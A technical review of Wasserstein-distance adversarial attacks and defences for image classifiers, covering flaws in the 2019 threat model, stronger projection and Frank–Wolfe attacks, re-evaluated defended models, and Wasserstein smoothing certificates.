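The 2019 accuracy figures depended on how Wong and colleagues defined the image Wasserstein ball and how well their projected Sinkhorn attack searched it. Hu and colleagues found that the definition admits images that are not small distortions, and Wu and colleagues found that the attack leaves most of the ball unexplored. Each group built a stronger attack, and under these attacks the adversarially trained digit classifier from 2019 lost nearly all its accuracy.

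### A dimmed image at distance zero

Wong and colleagues scale every image to a total brightness of 1, so an image and a darker copy of it become the same distribution. The pixel-transport distance between them is zero, and the definition therefore allows the darker copy at any radius, even zero. Hu and colleagues used this to build an attack that needs neither gradients nor a transport plan. They divided every pixel of the MNIST test digits by 30, and the adversarially trained model of 2019 misclassified 86 per cent of the resulting nearly black images.

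The projected Sinkhorn attack never exploited this gap, because it multiplies each projected image by the total brightness of the original, so the published attack results stand. The gap matters more for proofs of robustness, because a proof for the ball as first defined would also have to cover every dimmed copy. Dimming would not affect a classifier that rescaled its input to a fixed total brightness, but ordinary networks do not do this.

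The corrected ball has two further conditions:

$$\mathcal B(x,\epsilon)=\{x' : W_p(x,x')\le\epsilon,\ \ \|x'\|_1=\|x\|_1,\ \ 0\le x'_j\le 1\ \text{for every pixel } j\}.$$

The norm $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the pixel values, so the first added constraint requires equal total brightness. The second keeps every pixel between black and white, which transport alone does not ensure because an attacker can move brightness onto a pixel that is already white.

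Hu and colleagues' wording still leaves a smaller gap for colour images. They rescale each colour channel separately, but their brightness condition covers the three channels together. Read literally, it lets an attacker darken the red channel and brighten the blue one by the same total amount without adding to the measured distance. Their algorithm does not do this, because it moves brightness only within a channel. Comparing the totals channel by channel would close the gap. Wu and colleagues avoid the dimming problem by defining the distance only between images of equal total brightness.

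### Clamping a pixel can push an image out of the ball

When an $\ell_p$ attack makes a pixel brighter than white, the usual remedy is to clamp its value to 1. This is harmless in an $\ell_p$ ball because the original value was between 0 and 1, so clamping can only bring the new value closer to it. In a Wasserstein ball, clamping reduces the image's total brightness, which changes every other pixel's share of that total.

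In a row of eleven pixels, clamping and rescaling can increase the Wasserstein distance fivefold. Suppose the first and last pixels have brightness 1, the second has 0.5, and the rest are black. An attacker moves the 0.5 from the second pixel to the first. The total brightness is 2.5, so this moves 20 per cent of it by one position, a distance of 0.2. The first pixel now has brightness 1.5, and clamping cuts it to 1 and the total to 2. After rescaling, the first and last pixels each hold 50 per cent of the brightness, up from 40. To get there from the original image, half of the second pixel's 20 per cent must move one position to the left and the other half nine positions to the right, a distance of $0.1\times1+0.1\times9=1.0$.

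The 2019 attack also clamped its images. According to Hu and colleagues, it often used less than half of the allowed radius, so clamping rarely pushed its images outside the ball. When they built a stronger attack that reached the boundary, clamping made the images exceed the radius by 50 per cent on average, and sometimes by more than 200 per cent. A strong attack with clamping would therefore make models look less robust than they are at the stated radius.

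Their remedy is to add the upper limit to the projection. If $r$ is the value of a fully white pixel after rescaling, the projection must also satisfy $z_j\le r$. This adds one dual variable $\phi_j\ge0$ for each pixel to those of the original algorithm:

$$\phi_j\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda(w_j-r)-\beta_j\big),\qquad z_j=w_j-\frac{\beta_j+\phi_j}{\lambda}.$$

Where $\phi_j$ is positive, substituting the first formula into the second gives $z_j=r$, so the pixel is exactly white. The extra constraint increased the time needed to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the previous one's dual variables reduced this to 38 minutes.

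Wu and colleagues ignore the upper limit on pixel brightness during the search, then repair the image once at the end with a projection that also caps how much light each position may receive. The repair matters a lot on digits, which have many white pixels. In a batch of 100 digits at radius 0.5, their unrepaired attack made one pixel more than four times as bright as white. In the worst image, 15.8 per cent of the light was above the limit.

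### Searching over transport plans

The inaccurate projection was a separate problem. Wu and colleagues found that the projected Sinkhorn attack, again with a radius of 0.5, produced images at an average distance of only 0.11 from the originals on the batch of 100 digits.

To avoid the difficulty, they search over transport plans instead of images. Any plan $P$ whose row totals match the original image determines an altered image, because the column totals $z_j=\sum_iP_{ij}$ say how much light each position receives. The attack can therefore maximize the loss directly over plans:

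$$\max_{P\ge0}\ \ell\big(P^\top\mathbf 1,\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_jP_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}\le\delta,\qquad \delta=\epsilon\sum_ix_i .$$

Here $P^\top\mathbf 1$ is the vector of column totals. The gradient is no harder to compute than before. Light sent to position $j$ has the same effect on the loss wherever it comes from, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $P_{ij}$ equals its derivative with respect to pixel $j$.

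A gradient step turns the current plan into a table $G$ that usually breaks the constraints, so the attack must replace $G$ with the nearest plan that satisfies them. If the row totals were the only constraint, each row could be solved separately and exactly by sorting its entries. Only the transport budget ties the rows together. Wu and colleagues replace it with a penalty $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. For a given $\lambda$, they subtract $\lambda C_{ij}$ from each entry of $G$ and solve the rows separately.

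A higher price never produces a costlier plan, so bisection can find the right one. The algorithm starts with an interval that must contain the price, tries the midpoint and computes the cost of the resulting plan. If the cost exceeds $\delta$, the price was too low and the lower half of the interval drops out; otherwise the upper half does. The starting interval runs from 0 to

$$\frac{2\max_{i,j}|G_{ij}|+\max_ix_i}{\min_{i\ne j}C_{ij}} .$$

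In practice the upper end was often between 2 and 3, and 15 halvings were enough for a tolerance of 0.0001.

In the earlier two-pixel image, all the brightness is in the first pixel. The budget is 0.1, and the gradient step gives a first row of $(0.7,\,0.3)$. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the second entry gives $(0.7,\ 0.3-\lambda)$. As long as $\lambda$ is at most 0.6, the nearest non-negative row that adds up to 1 is $(0.7+\lambda/2,\ 0.3-\lambda/2)$, with a transport cost of $0.3-\lambda/2$. The search for $\lambda$ starts with the interval from 0 to 2.4. The first two midpoints, 1.2 and 0.6, are so high that no light moves. The next, 0.3, gives a cost of 0.15, which is over the budget, and 0.45 gives 0.075, which is under it. The search converges to 0.4, where the cost is exactly 0.1 and the image is $(0.9,\,0.1)$. If the gradient step had stayed within the budget, $\lambda$ would have been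 zero and the plan would not have changed. Projected Sinkhorn, by contrast, can change a plan that is already within the budget.

Wu and colleagues correctly call their projection exact, but it finds the nearest plan rather than the nearest image. These can differ because many plans produce the same image. Either is enough for an attack, which only has to raise the loss inside the ball. To check their method, they applied it to the two random images on which projected Sinkhorn had ended too far inside the ball, and it ended at the correct distances to three decimal places.

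### Frank–Wolfe, an attack without projection

The second attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method (1956). At each step $t$, it replaces the loss by its linear approximation, finds the plan within the budget that maximizes this approximation, and mixes that plan with the current one, giving the new plan a weight of $2/(t+1)$. A mixture of two plans that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them, so the method needs no projection.

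The best plan for a linear objective is easy to find unless destinations tie. For a given penalty on moving light, each pixel sends its light to the destination with the lowest score after the penalty is added. If two destinations tie, the penalty does not determine how to split the light between them. Suppose the first of two pixels holds all the light, the budget is 0.5, and the linear score, where lower is better, is 1 for staying and −1 for moving. The best plan moves half of the light. At the correct penalty of 2, staying and moving both score 1, so a tiny rounding error can send all the light across, which uses twice the budget.

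To break the ties, Wu and colleagues add a small entropy term with weight $\gamma=0.001$. Writing $H_{ij}$ for the linear score, they obtain

$$P_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{e^{-(H_{ij}+\lambda C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{-(H_{ik}+\lambda C_{ik})/\gamma}} .$$

Each pixel now divides its light smoothly among destinations with similar scores, and bisection finds $\lambda$ as before. Unlike projected Sinkhorn, this method does not slow down as the entropy term shrinks, so the term can stay small. Each round of bisection takes a third to a half as long as in the exact projection.

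### Three ways to state a radius

The three papers give their radii in different units. Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues state the share of the image's total brightness that may move by one pixel. Hu and colleagues multiply the radius by the number of pixels. For colour images, they also rescale each of the three channels to a total of 1 and add up the channels' distances. The other two groups measure against the total brightness of all channels together. If the channels are equally bright, the sum is three times the figure the other two groups would get.

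| Paper | Printed radius | Digit: 10% of the light moves one pixel | Small colour photograph: the same in each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Share of total brightness times distance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Share of total brightness times distance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Distance summed over channels, times pixel count | 78 | 307 |

The last entry assumes that a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, one per position. If each of the 3,072 channel values counts as a pixel, the entry is 922. A printed radius of 100 is therefore about 0.13 on MNIST and about 0.03 or 0.01 on CIFAR-10, depending on how pixels are counted.

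Ground costs can also differ. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* measures distance along rows and columns, so a diagonal neighbour is at distance 2, compared with 1.41 in the three papers above. Its ball is therefore somewhat smaller at the same radius.

### Ordinary models under the stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues compared the attacks on the two ordinarily trained networks from 2019 and on a standard network for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. All the attacks used 5-by-5 local plans, so window size does not explain the differences.

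| Undefended model and radius | Projected Sinkhorn | Exact projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.0% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The comparison favours projected Sinkhorn. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it uses the smallest entropy term that did not cause numerical failures. With the 2019 setting for CIFAR-10, accuracy at radius 0.005 was 85.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues also let projected Sinkhorn break the limit on pixel values, but repaired the images from their own attacks to meet that limit. Without the repair, exact projection would have lowered MNIST accuracy at radius 0.1 to 42.6 per cent instead of 63.4. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, 72 of which the network classified correctly before the attack.

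Moving half a per cent of an image's light by one pixel, a radius of 0.005, is enough to ruin an ordinary photograph classifier. This reflects the weakness of the classifier more than the threat model, but it also shows how much the 2019 attack by Wong and colleagues underestimated the danger. That attack needed a radius of 0.01 to fool the same network on a quarter of the images.

Hu and colleagues kept the Sinkhorn projection and changed the gradient step. The 2019 attack uses only the sign of the gradient, whereas theirs changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, which concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that most affect the loss. It also takes much larger steps, of up to 6 per cent of the image's total brightness in a single pixel. Larger steps alone lowered the accuracy of the defended CIFAR-10 model at a printed radius of 100 from 82 to 55 per cent, and the proportional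 step lowered it further to 20. On MNIST the figures were 94, 88 and 39 per cent, so there the form of the step mattered more than its size. Large steps probably help because they outweigh the inward pull of the entropy term.

### The defended models of 2019

Both groups attacked the models that Wong and colleagues had trained against projected Sinkhorn. The table lists the results, with all radii in the 2019 paper's unit.

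| Defended model | Radius | Projected Sinkhorn | Stronger attack | Stronger attack by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 95.0% | 1.1% | Wu and colleagues |
| MNIST | 0.13 | 94% | 39% | Hu and colleagues |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 86.5% | 0.6% | Wu and colleagues |
| MNIST | 0.64 | 83% | 1% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 81.5% | 41.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | about 0.03 | 82% | 20% | Hu and colleagues |
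| CIFAR-10 | about 0.16 | 80% | 1% | Hu and colleagues |

The accuracies reported in 2019 no longer hold. The defended MNIST model had 86 per cent accuracy at radius 1, but now has about 1 per cent at the smaller radius of 0.64. The defended CIFAR-10 model had 76 per cent at radius 0.1. Hu and colleagues reduced this to 9 per cent at a printed radius of 200, which converts to less than 0.1 whichever way the pixels are counted.

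On MNIST the defence made the network less robust. At radius 0.1, the exact-projection attack left the undefended network with 63.4 per cent accuracy and the defended one with 1.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the attack used in training, learning to resist the blurry changes that projected Sinkhorn makes but becoming more vulnerable to others. The CIFAR-10 defence was weaker than first reported but still helped, with about 41 per cent accuracy at radius 0.005 against 3.4 per cent for the undefended network.

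Training against a stronger attack produces more robust models. Wu and colleagues used the Frank–Wolfe attack for training because it is fast. Their MNIST model, trained at radius 0.3, keeps 59.7 per cent accuracy at radius 0.5 under the strongest of their three attacks, compared with 0.6 per cent for the 2019 model. Training at radius 0.4 or 0.5 collapsed. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained at radius 0.005, keeps 56.8 per cent accuracy at that radius, compared with 41.2 per cent for the 2019 model. However, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model on unaltered photographs is 82.6 per cent, about 12 points lower than with ordinary training. That is a large loss for protection against moving half a per cent of the light by one pixel.

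Hu and colleagues also retrained both models with their own attack. On MNIST, accuracy under that attack is 81 per cent at a printed radius of 100 and 41 per cent at 400 (about 0.5 in the common unit). On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls to 43 per cent at 200 and stays there up to 1600. A radius eight times larger should let an attacker do more damage, so the plateau more likely means that the attack stops making progress than that 43 per cent of the images are safe.

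When Wu and colleagues ran Frank–Wolfe on the defended MNIST model of 2019 and then brought the pixel values back into the valid range, accuracy rose from 4.8 per cent at radius 0.1 to 39.6 per cent at radius 0.5. True robustness cannot rise with the radius, since each ball contains all the smaller ones. Accuracy rose because correcting the pixel values was undoing the attack. Exact projection found adversarial examples for almost all the same digits, which is a good reason to run several attacks and rely on the lowest accuracy.

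### Shifts, rotations and blur

The image Wasserstein ball was supposed to describe ordinary distortions better than an $\ell_p$ ball does. Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing an ordinary model with their Wasserstein-trained one on test images altered by fixed shifts, rotations and Gaussian blurs.

| Distortion | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
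|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 10% of the width | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 97.7% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, three pixels wide | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, seven pixels wide | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

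On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein-trained model improved clearly only under blur, by 34 points at the smallest width. It gained 6 points under rotation by 20 degrees. On MNIST, it was worse under nearly every distortion, and much of the gap was already present on undistorted digits.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a blur three pixels wide has a pixel-transport distance of 0.8, and a shift by 5 per cent of the width has a distance of 1.0. The shift lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 0.3 points, while the blur lowers it by 60. The distance is therefore a poor predictor of which distortions will fool a given network. The ordinary network had almost no room to improve on shifts, and blur, which exchanges light between neighbouring pixels, is the distortion most like the fine-grained changes that a small ball permits.

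Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, repeated the test on MNIST with both earlier groups' models and his own. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the ordinary model scored 93.7 per cent, and the three Wasserstein-trained models scored between 84.6 and 92.7. Results for shifts were similar, except that Hu and colleagues' model was about two points ahead at the largest shift.

Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that current defences cover too small a radius. Shifting a digit by one pixel produces an image at a Wasserstein distance of 1.0, well beyond the radius at which any of these models remains accurate. The second is that the ball is too permissive. A shift moves all the light in the same direction, but the ball also includes every way of scattering it within the radius, and a model has to use its capacity to resist them all.

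They therefore consider limiting how much the movements within a plan may differ from each other. Writing $i$ and $j$ for the positions of two pixels, and scaling the plan to a total of 1, they would bound the variance

$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|j-i\|^2-\Big\|\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,(j-i)\Big\|^2 .$$

It is zero for a pure shift of any length, because all the light moves by the same vector. The second term makes the constraint non-convex, so the existing projection methods don't apply, and Hu and colleagues leave the approach as an idea. For distortions known in advance, they consider adding distorted copies to the training data effective.

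Wu and colleagues traced the outline-shaped perturbations of 2019 to the entropy term. Their Frank–Wolfe attack reproduced the outlines when they raised the term's weight $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 10. The outlines therefore don't support the threat model either, because an attacker who uses the Wasserstein ball well does not produce natural-looking distortions.

### Other forms of the transport problem

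Subramanyam drops the requirement of equal total brightness. In unbalanced optimal transport, a transport plan need not match the two images exactly, but a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence discourages the mismatch. This avoids rescaling but lets brightness change again, which Hu and colleagues had ruled out. At the weight Subramanyam uses, the penalty for erasing a unit of light is 0.01, compared with 1 for moving it by one pixel.

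The resulting attack is fast. It reduces the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' defended MNIST model to zero and that of Hu and colleagues' to 4.7 per cent. Both groups' defended CIFAR-10 models fall below 1 per cent. Subramanyam notes that his distance is not comparable with theirs, so the figures do not show that these models fail within the corrected ball at any particular radius.

Some attacks use the Wasserstein distance without restricting images to a Wasserstein ball. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) describes an attack that changes the internal features from which a decoder network produces an image, while minimizing the distance to the original. Minimizing the Wasserstein distance left fewer grey artefacts around digits than minimizing the $\ell_2$ distance.

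For a signal that varies only over time, the computational difficulty largely disappears. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, attacked classifiers of electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In one dimension, the order-1 distance has a closed form:

$$W_1(u,v)=\sum_i\Big|\sum_{j\le i}(u_j-v_j)\Big| .$$

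The inner sum is the amount that must cross from position $i$ to position $i+1$. In the row of eleven pixels above, it is 0.1 at each of the ten crossings, which add up to the distance of 1.0. The formula measures a transport cost only if both signals are non-negative and have the same total, and a raw voltage trace meets neither condition.

Wang and colleagues use gradient descent on this formula to bring the signal back into the Wasserstein ball, though not necessarily to the nearest point. They first clip the signal to an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Enlarging the $\ell_\infty$ ball at first let the attack fool more classifiers, because more signals were available. Beyond some size, the success rate levelled off or fell because the descent no longer found good solutions in the larger space. They also tested their attack against Wasserstein smoothing, a certified defence designed for images, which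 recovered some accuracy but in many cases not much.

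## Wasserstein smoothing: a certificate for one image

A certificate for one image covers every attack within its radius, so stronger attacks cannot overturn it as they did the accuracy figures of 2019. In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi (2019) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first certified defence for the image Wasserstein ball. They add random noise to the movement of brightness between neighbouring pixels, then derive a safe radius from how consistently a classifier labels the noisy copies.

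### Why ranges for single pixels fail

Many methods for verifying neural networks start from a range of possible values for each pixel. They compute the range of values each unit in the first layer can take, then repeat this layer by layer up to the output. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the pixel ranges describe the threat exactly, because the attacker may change every pixel by the full amount at once.

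Wong and colleagues examined whether such methods could cover the image Wasserstein ball. Part of the approach carries over, because one existing certificate only needs the maximum of a linear function over the ball, which a simplified version of projected Sinkhorn can find. The ranges are the obstacle, because a small Wasserstein perturbation can empty any single pixel into its neighbours or fill it from them.

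For example, a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph at uniform half brightness holds 1,536 units of light across its three channels. Moving 0.5 units from one pixel to the next within a channel turns the first pixel black and the second white in that channel. This is a Wasserstein distance of $0.5/1536$, or about 0.00033. Even at this small radius, any single pixel value can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A verifier that tracks only each pixel's range has to allow for every possible image, although the attacker can make just one such move. Wong and colleagues concluded that certificates for this threat would need fundamentally new techniques.

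### Flows between adjacent pixels

Levine and Feizi avoid the problem by describing an attack through the brightness that crosses each border between two pixels. A flow $\delta$ assigns one number to every pair of horizontal or vertical neighbours. A positive $\delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j}$ is the net amount that moves right from the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and a negative value means movement to the left. In the same way, $\delta^{\downarrow}_{i,j}$ is the net amount that moves down. Applying the flow to an image $x$ gives

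$$\Delta(x,\delta)_{i,j}=x_{i,j}+\delta^{\downarrow}_{i-1,j}-\delta^{\downarrow}_{i,j}+\delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j-1}-\delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j},$$

with no flow across the edge of the image. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has $2\times28\times27=1512$ such borders, compared with 614,656 entries in a full transport plan.

Whatever leaves one pixel enters another, so the total brightness never changes. Applying $\delta$ and then $\delta'$ has the same effect as applying $\delta+\delta'$ once. Unlike brightness relayed by local transport plans, a flow can pass through a black pixel, because the formula combines inflow and outflow in a single step.

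The $\ell_1$ norm of a flow is the sum of the absolute amounts that cross all the borders. Levine and Feizi's central lemma, which builds on a 2007 result by Haibin Ling and Kazunori Okada, equates the smallest such norm with the pixel-transport distance:

$$W_1(x,x')=\min_{\delta:\ x'=\Delta(x,\delta)}\|\delta\|_1 .$$

The ground cost here counts steps along rows and columns.

For a single row of $n$ pixels, the lemma reduces to the formula already used for electrocardiograms, which follows from cumulative sums. Let $\delta_i$ be the net amount that crosses from pixel $i$ to pixel $i+1$, so that $x'_i=x_i+\delta_{i-1}-\delta_i$. Adding up these equations for the first $i$ pixels cancels all the flows between them and leaves

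$$\delta_i=\sum_{j\le i}x_j-\sum_{j\le i}x'_j .$$

Only one flow therefore turns $x$ into $x'$, and its norm is the least transport cost. A unit of brightness travelling $d$ positions crosses $d$ borders, so the cost of a plan is the total amount it carries across all borders. Every plan must carry at least $|\delta_i|$ across border $i$, because the pixels to the left of it must together lose or gain exactly that much. The plan that takes brightness from left to right and fills the destinations in the same order achieves this minimum at every border, because it never carries brightness both ways across a border.

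For example, turning $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,0)$ into $(0,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$ requires the flow $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, whose norm is 1. One transport plan moves half of the brightness by two positions, and another moves each half by one. Both plans have this flow and the same transport cost.

In two dimensions, moving a plan's brightness along rows and columns in single steps gives a flow whose norm is at most the plan's cost. The norm can be smaller because opposite movements across a border cancel. Conversely, removing any closed loops from a flow leaves paths from pixels that lose brightness to pixels that gain it. Sending each path's brightness straight to its end gives a plan whose cost is at most the flow's norm.

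In two dimensions, many flows connect the same two images because mass can circulate in loops. If 0.1 units circulate clockwise around four pixels, no pixel changes, but the norm of the flow is 0.4. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 729 independent loops. The distance between two images is the smallest norm among the flows that connect them.

### From noise to a guaranteed radius

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with its average output over many noisy copies of the input. Two similar images have similar collections of noisy copies, so the average cannot change abruptly between them. Levine and Feizi draw an independent random flow for every border from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. They apply these flows to the image, classify the result with an ordinary network, and repeat with new noise. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

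Suppose an attacker turns $x$ into $\tilde x=\Delta(x,\delta^*)$, where $\delta^*$ is the smallest flow that does so and has norm $r$. Because flows add up, a noisy copy of $\tilde x$ is

$$\Delta(\tilde x,\delta)=\Delta(x,\delta^*+\delta).$$

The attack therefore has the same effect as leaving the image alone and shifting the noise by $\delta^*$.

Laplace noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has density proportional to $e^{-\sqrt2|t|/\sigma}$, so shifting it by $s$ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt2|s|/\sigma}$. The noise is independent across borders, so these factors multiply, and their product is at most $e^{\sqrt2\,r/\sigma}$. No label's probability can grow or shrink by more than this factor.

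Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy of $x$ the most common label. After the attack, this probability is at least $p\,e^{-\sqrt2r/\sigma}$, and any other label has at most $(1-p)\,e^{\sqrt2r/\sigma}$. The label cannot change as long as

$$p\ \ge\ e^{2\sqrt2\,r/\sigma}(1-p).$$

This condition uses distances along rows and columns, while Wong and colleagues use straight lines. The row-and-column distance between two pixels is at most $\sqrt2$ times the straight-line distance, with the largest ratio along a diagonal. Every image within a straight-line radius $\rho$ is therefore within a row-and-column radius of $\sqrt2\rho$. Substituting $r=\sqrt2\rho$ gives the condition that Levine and Feizi use in their experiments, and solving it for $\rho$ gives the radius:

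$$p\ \ge\ e^{4\rho/\sigma}(1-p),\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma}{4}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the radius is $0.0025\times\log 99\approx0.0115$.

The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so Levine and Feizi estimate it with a procedure that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published for a different kind of noise. They use 1,000 noisy copies to find the most common label, then another 10,000 to compute a lower bound on $p$ with 95 per cent confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, this bound is only about 0.9997, so the certified radius at $\sigma=0.01$ can never exceed about 0.020. This limit grows only logarithmically with the number of copies, so doubling it would take about 33 million copies.

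Each certificate covers one image, one radius and one label. With 95 per cent confidence, the smoothed classifier gives every image within $\rho$ of $x$ the same label as $x$. That label may be wrong, although Levine and Feizi count only correct ones in their results. The confidence level applies to each certificate separately, so among 10,000 certificates up to 500 could be expected to fail. The guarantee applies to the exact probabilities, which a working system has to estimate from a limited number of copies, and the system may abstain when the vote is close.

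The theorem applies only to pairs of images that each have a total brightness of 1, so it covers a dimmed copy only if the system first rescales its input. It otherwise covers more than the corrected image Wasserstein ball, because it includes images with pixels brighter than white. It holds for any transport plan, not just 5-by-5 ones. It does not cover a dataset as a whole, unlike the guarantee in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022), where the attacker can choose which images to alter.

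### Certified radii on digits and photographs

Levine and Feizi used the same network designs as Wong and colleagues and trained them on noisy images. They report the median certified radius, the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct label. For comparison, they also smoothed a classifier by adding Laplace noise directly to the pixels.

| Noise $\sigma$ on MNIST | Flow noise: accuracy | Flow noise: median radius | Pixel noise: accuracy | Pixel noise: median radius |
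|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71% | 0.0101 | 98.87% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98% | 0.0132 | 97.44% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99% | 0.0095 | 91.11% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22% | 0 | 61.44% | 0 |

More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also lowers $p$ because the network makes more mistakes. Flow noise works best at $\sigma=0.01$. At $\sigma=0.005$, the median radius of 0.0101 is the highest that 10,000 noisy copies can support, so for at least half of the digits every copy received the correct label. More copies would have raised the median.

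Within a radius of 0.0132, an attacker can move 1.32 per cent of the image's total brightness by one pixel. If the digit's total brightness equals that of 100 white pixels, this is the brightness of about 1.3 white pixels. Shifting the whole digit by one pixel corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of 1, about 76 times the radius.

For the CIFAR-10 photographs, Levine and Feizi add independent noise to each colour channel, since the attack does not move brightness between channels.

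| Noise $\sigma$ on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.01% | 0.000101 |
| 0.0001 | 83.39% | 0.000179 |
| 0.0002 | 77.57% | 0.000223 |
| 0.0005 | 68.75% | 0.000209 |
| 0.001 | 61.65% | 0.000127 |

The best median radius, 0.000223, corresponds to moving 0.022 per cent of the image's brightness by one pixel. In the half-bright photograph, this is 0.34 units of light in total, or 87 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an image file. The attacker could lower 87 of the 3,072 pixel values by one step each and raise their neighbours by the same amount, a change nobody would see. The network with this guarantee is about 17 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network of Wong and colleagues.

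The radius is much smaller than on digits partly because a photograph's brightness is spread over more pixel values. In a digit with 100 white pixels, each holds 0.01 of the total, whereas each pixel value in the half-bright photograph holds about 0.0003, so noise that a digit classifier tolerates would overwhelm the photograph. Levine and Feizi point out that ordinary photograph classifiers are also easier to attack.

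### Why noise on flows beats noise on pixels

Adding noise to pixels gives a certificate for the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of all the pixel changes. To use it against brightness movements, Levine and Feizi prove that for images with a total brightness of 1,

$$\|x-x'\|_1\le 2\,W_1(x,x').$$

Moving an amount $m$ from one pixel to another changes each of them by at most $m$, so it adds at most $2m$ to the $\ell_1$ distance. The amount times the distance moved is at least $m$, because two different pixels are at least one position apart. The $\ell_1$ distance is therefore at most twice the pixel-transport distance. The two sides of this bound are equal when, for example, a single bright pixel sends half of its light to the pixel next to it, which gives an $\ell_1$ distance of 1 and a pixel-transport distance of 0.5.

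A certificate for $\ell_1$ radius $2\rho$ therefore covers the image Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$. The condition for pixel noise becomes $p\ge e^{4\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}(1-p)$. At the same $p$ and $\sigma$, flow noise certifies a radius $\sqrt2$ times as large.

The measured advantage is bigger. At $\sigma=0.01$, the median radius with flow noise is 2.5 times the one with pixel noise, and it is still 2.1 times as large when each method uses its best setting. The rest of the difference comes from the network, which at $\sigma=0.01$ labels 94.95 per cent of digits correctly with flow noise and 89.32 per cent with pixel noise.

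Levine and Feizi explain this by considering the total brightness of a square patch of $k$ by $k$ pixels, which might indicate whether the patch contains part of a digit. Pixel noise adds $k^2$ independent errors to this total, so its variance is $k^2\sigma^2$, proportional to the patch's area. With flow noise, movements inside the patch cancel and only flow across the $4k$ pixel borders on its edge changes the total, so the variance is $4k\sigma^2$, proportional to the perimeter.

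For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels at $\sigma=0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.1 with pixel noise and 0.063 with flow noise. Flow noise has the larger standard deviation in patches narrower than four pixels. A single pixel receives noise across four borders, so its standard deviation is $2\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$. In the digit with 100 white pixels, that is twice the brightness of a white pixel. The network evidently recognises digits from larger regions, where flow noise is weaker than pixel noise.

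### A hundredfold gap between proof and attack

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifiers with projected Sinkhorn. A vote between labels has no useful gradient, so they attacked the average of the network's output probabilities over 128 noisy copies of the image. After each step, they checked the attacked image with a full vote of 10,000 copies and counted an abstention as a success for the attacker. Repeating a random vote up to 200 times gives the attacker extra chances, so the results slightly understate how well the classifier resists this attack.

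The smoothed classifiers did much better than ordinary networks on both datasets. On MNIST, they also did better than the binarized and $\ell_\infty$-certified models and, for small changes, better than the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training did better on CIFAR-10 and, for large changes, on MNIST. That ranking is now doubtful because stronger attacks later broke the adversarially trained models.

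The median radius at which the attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius. The true limit for a typical image lies somewhere between the two, and stronger attacks or tighter certificates could narrow the gap.

Wong and colleagues started each MNIST attack in their evaluation at radius 0.3 and increased the radius until the attack succeeded. Levine and Feizi kept these settings, so no recorded radius could be below 0.3, which is 23 times the certified median. The attack was also weak. Hu and colleagues found that the average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network fell from 0.443 with the 2019 attack to 0.135 with their own. They did not test a smoothed classifier, but there is little reason to expect the 2019 figures for such a classifier to be accurate.

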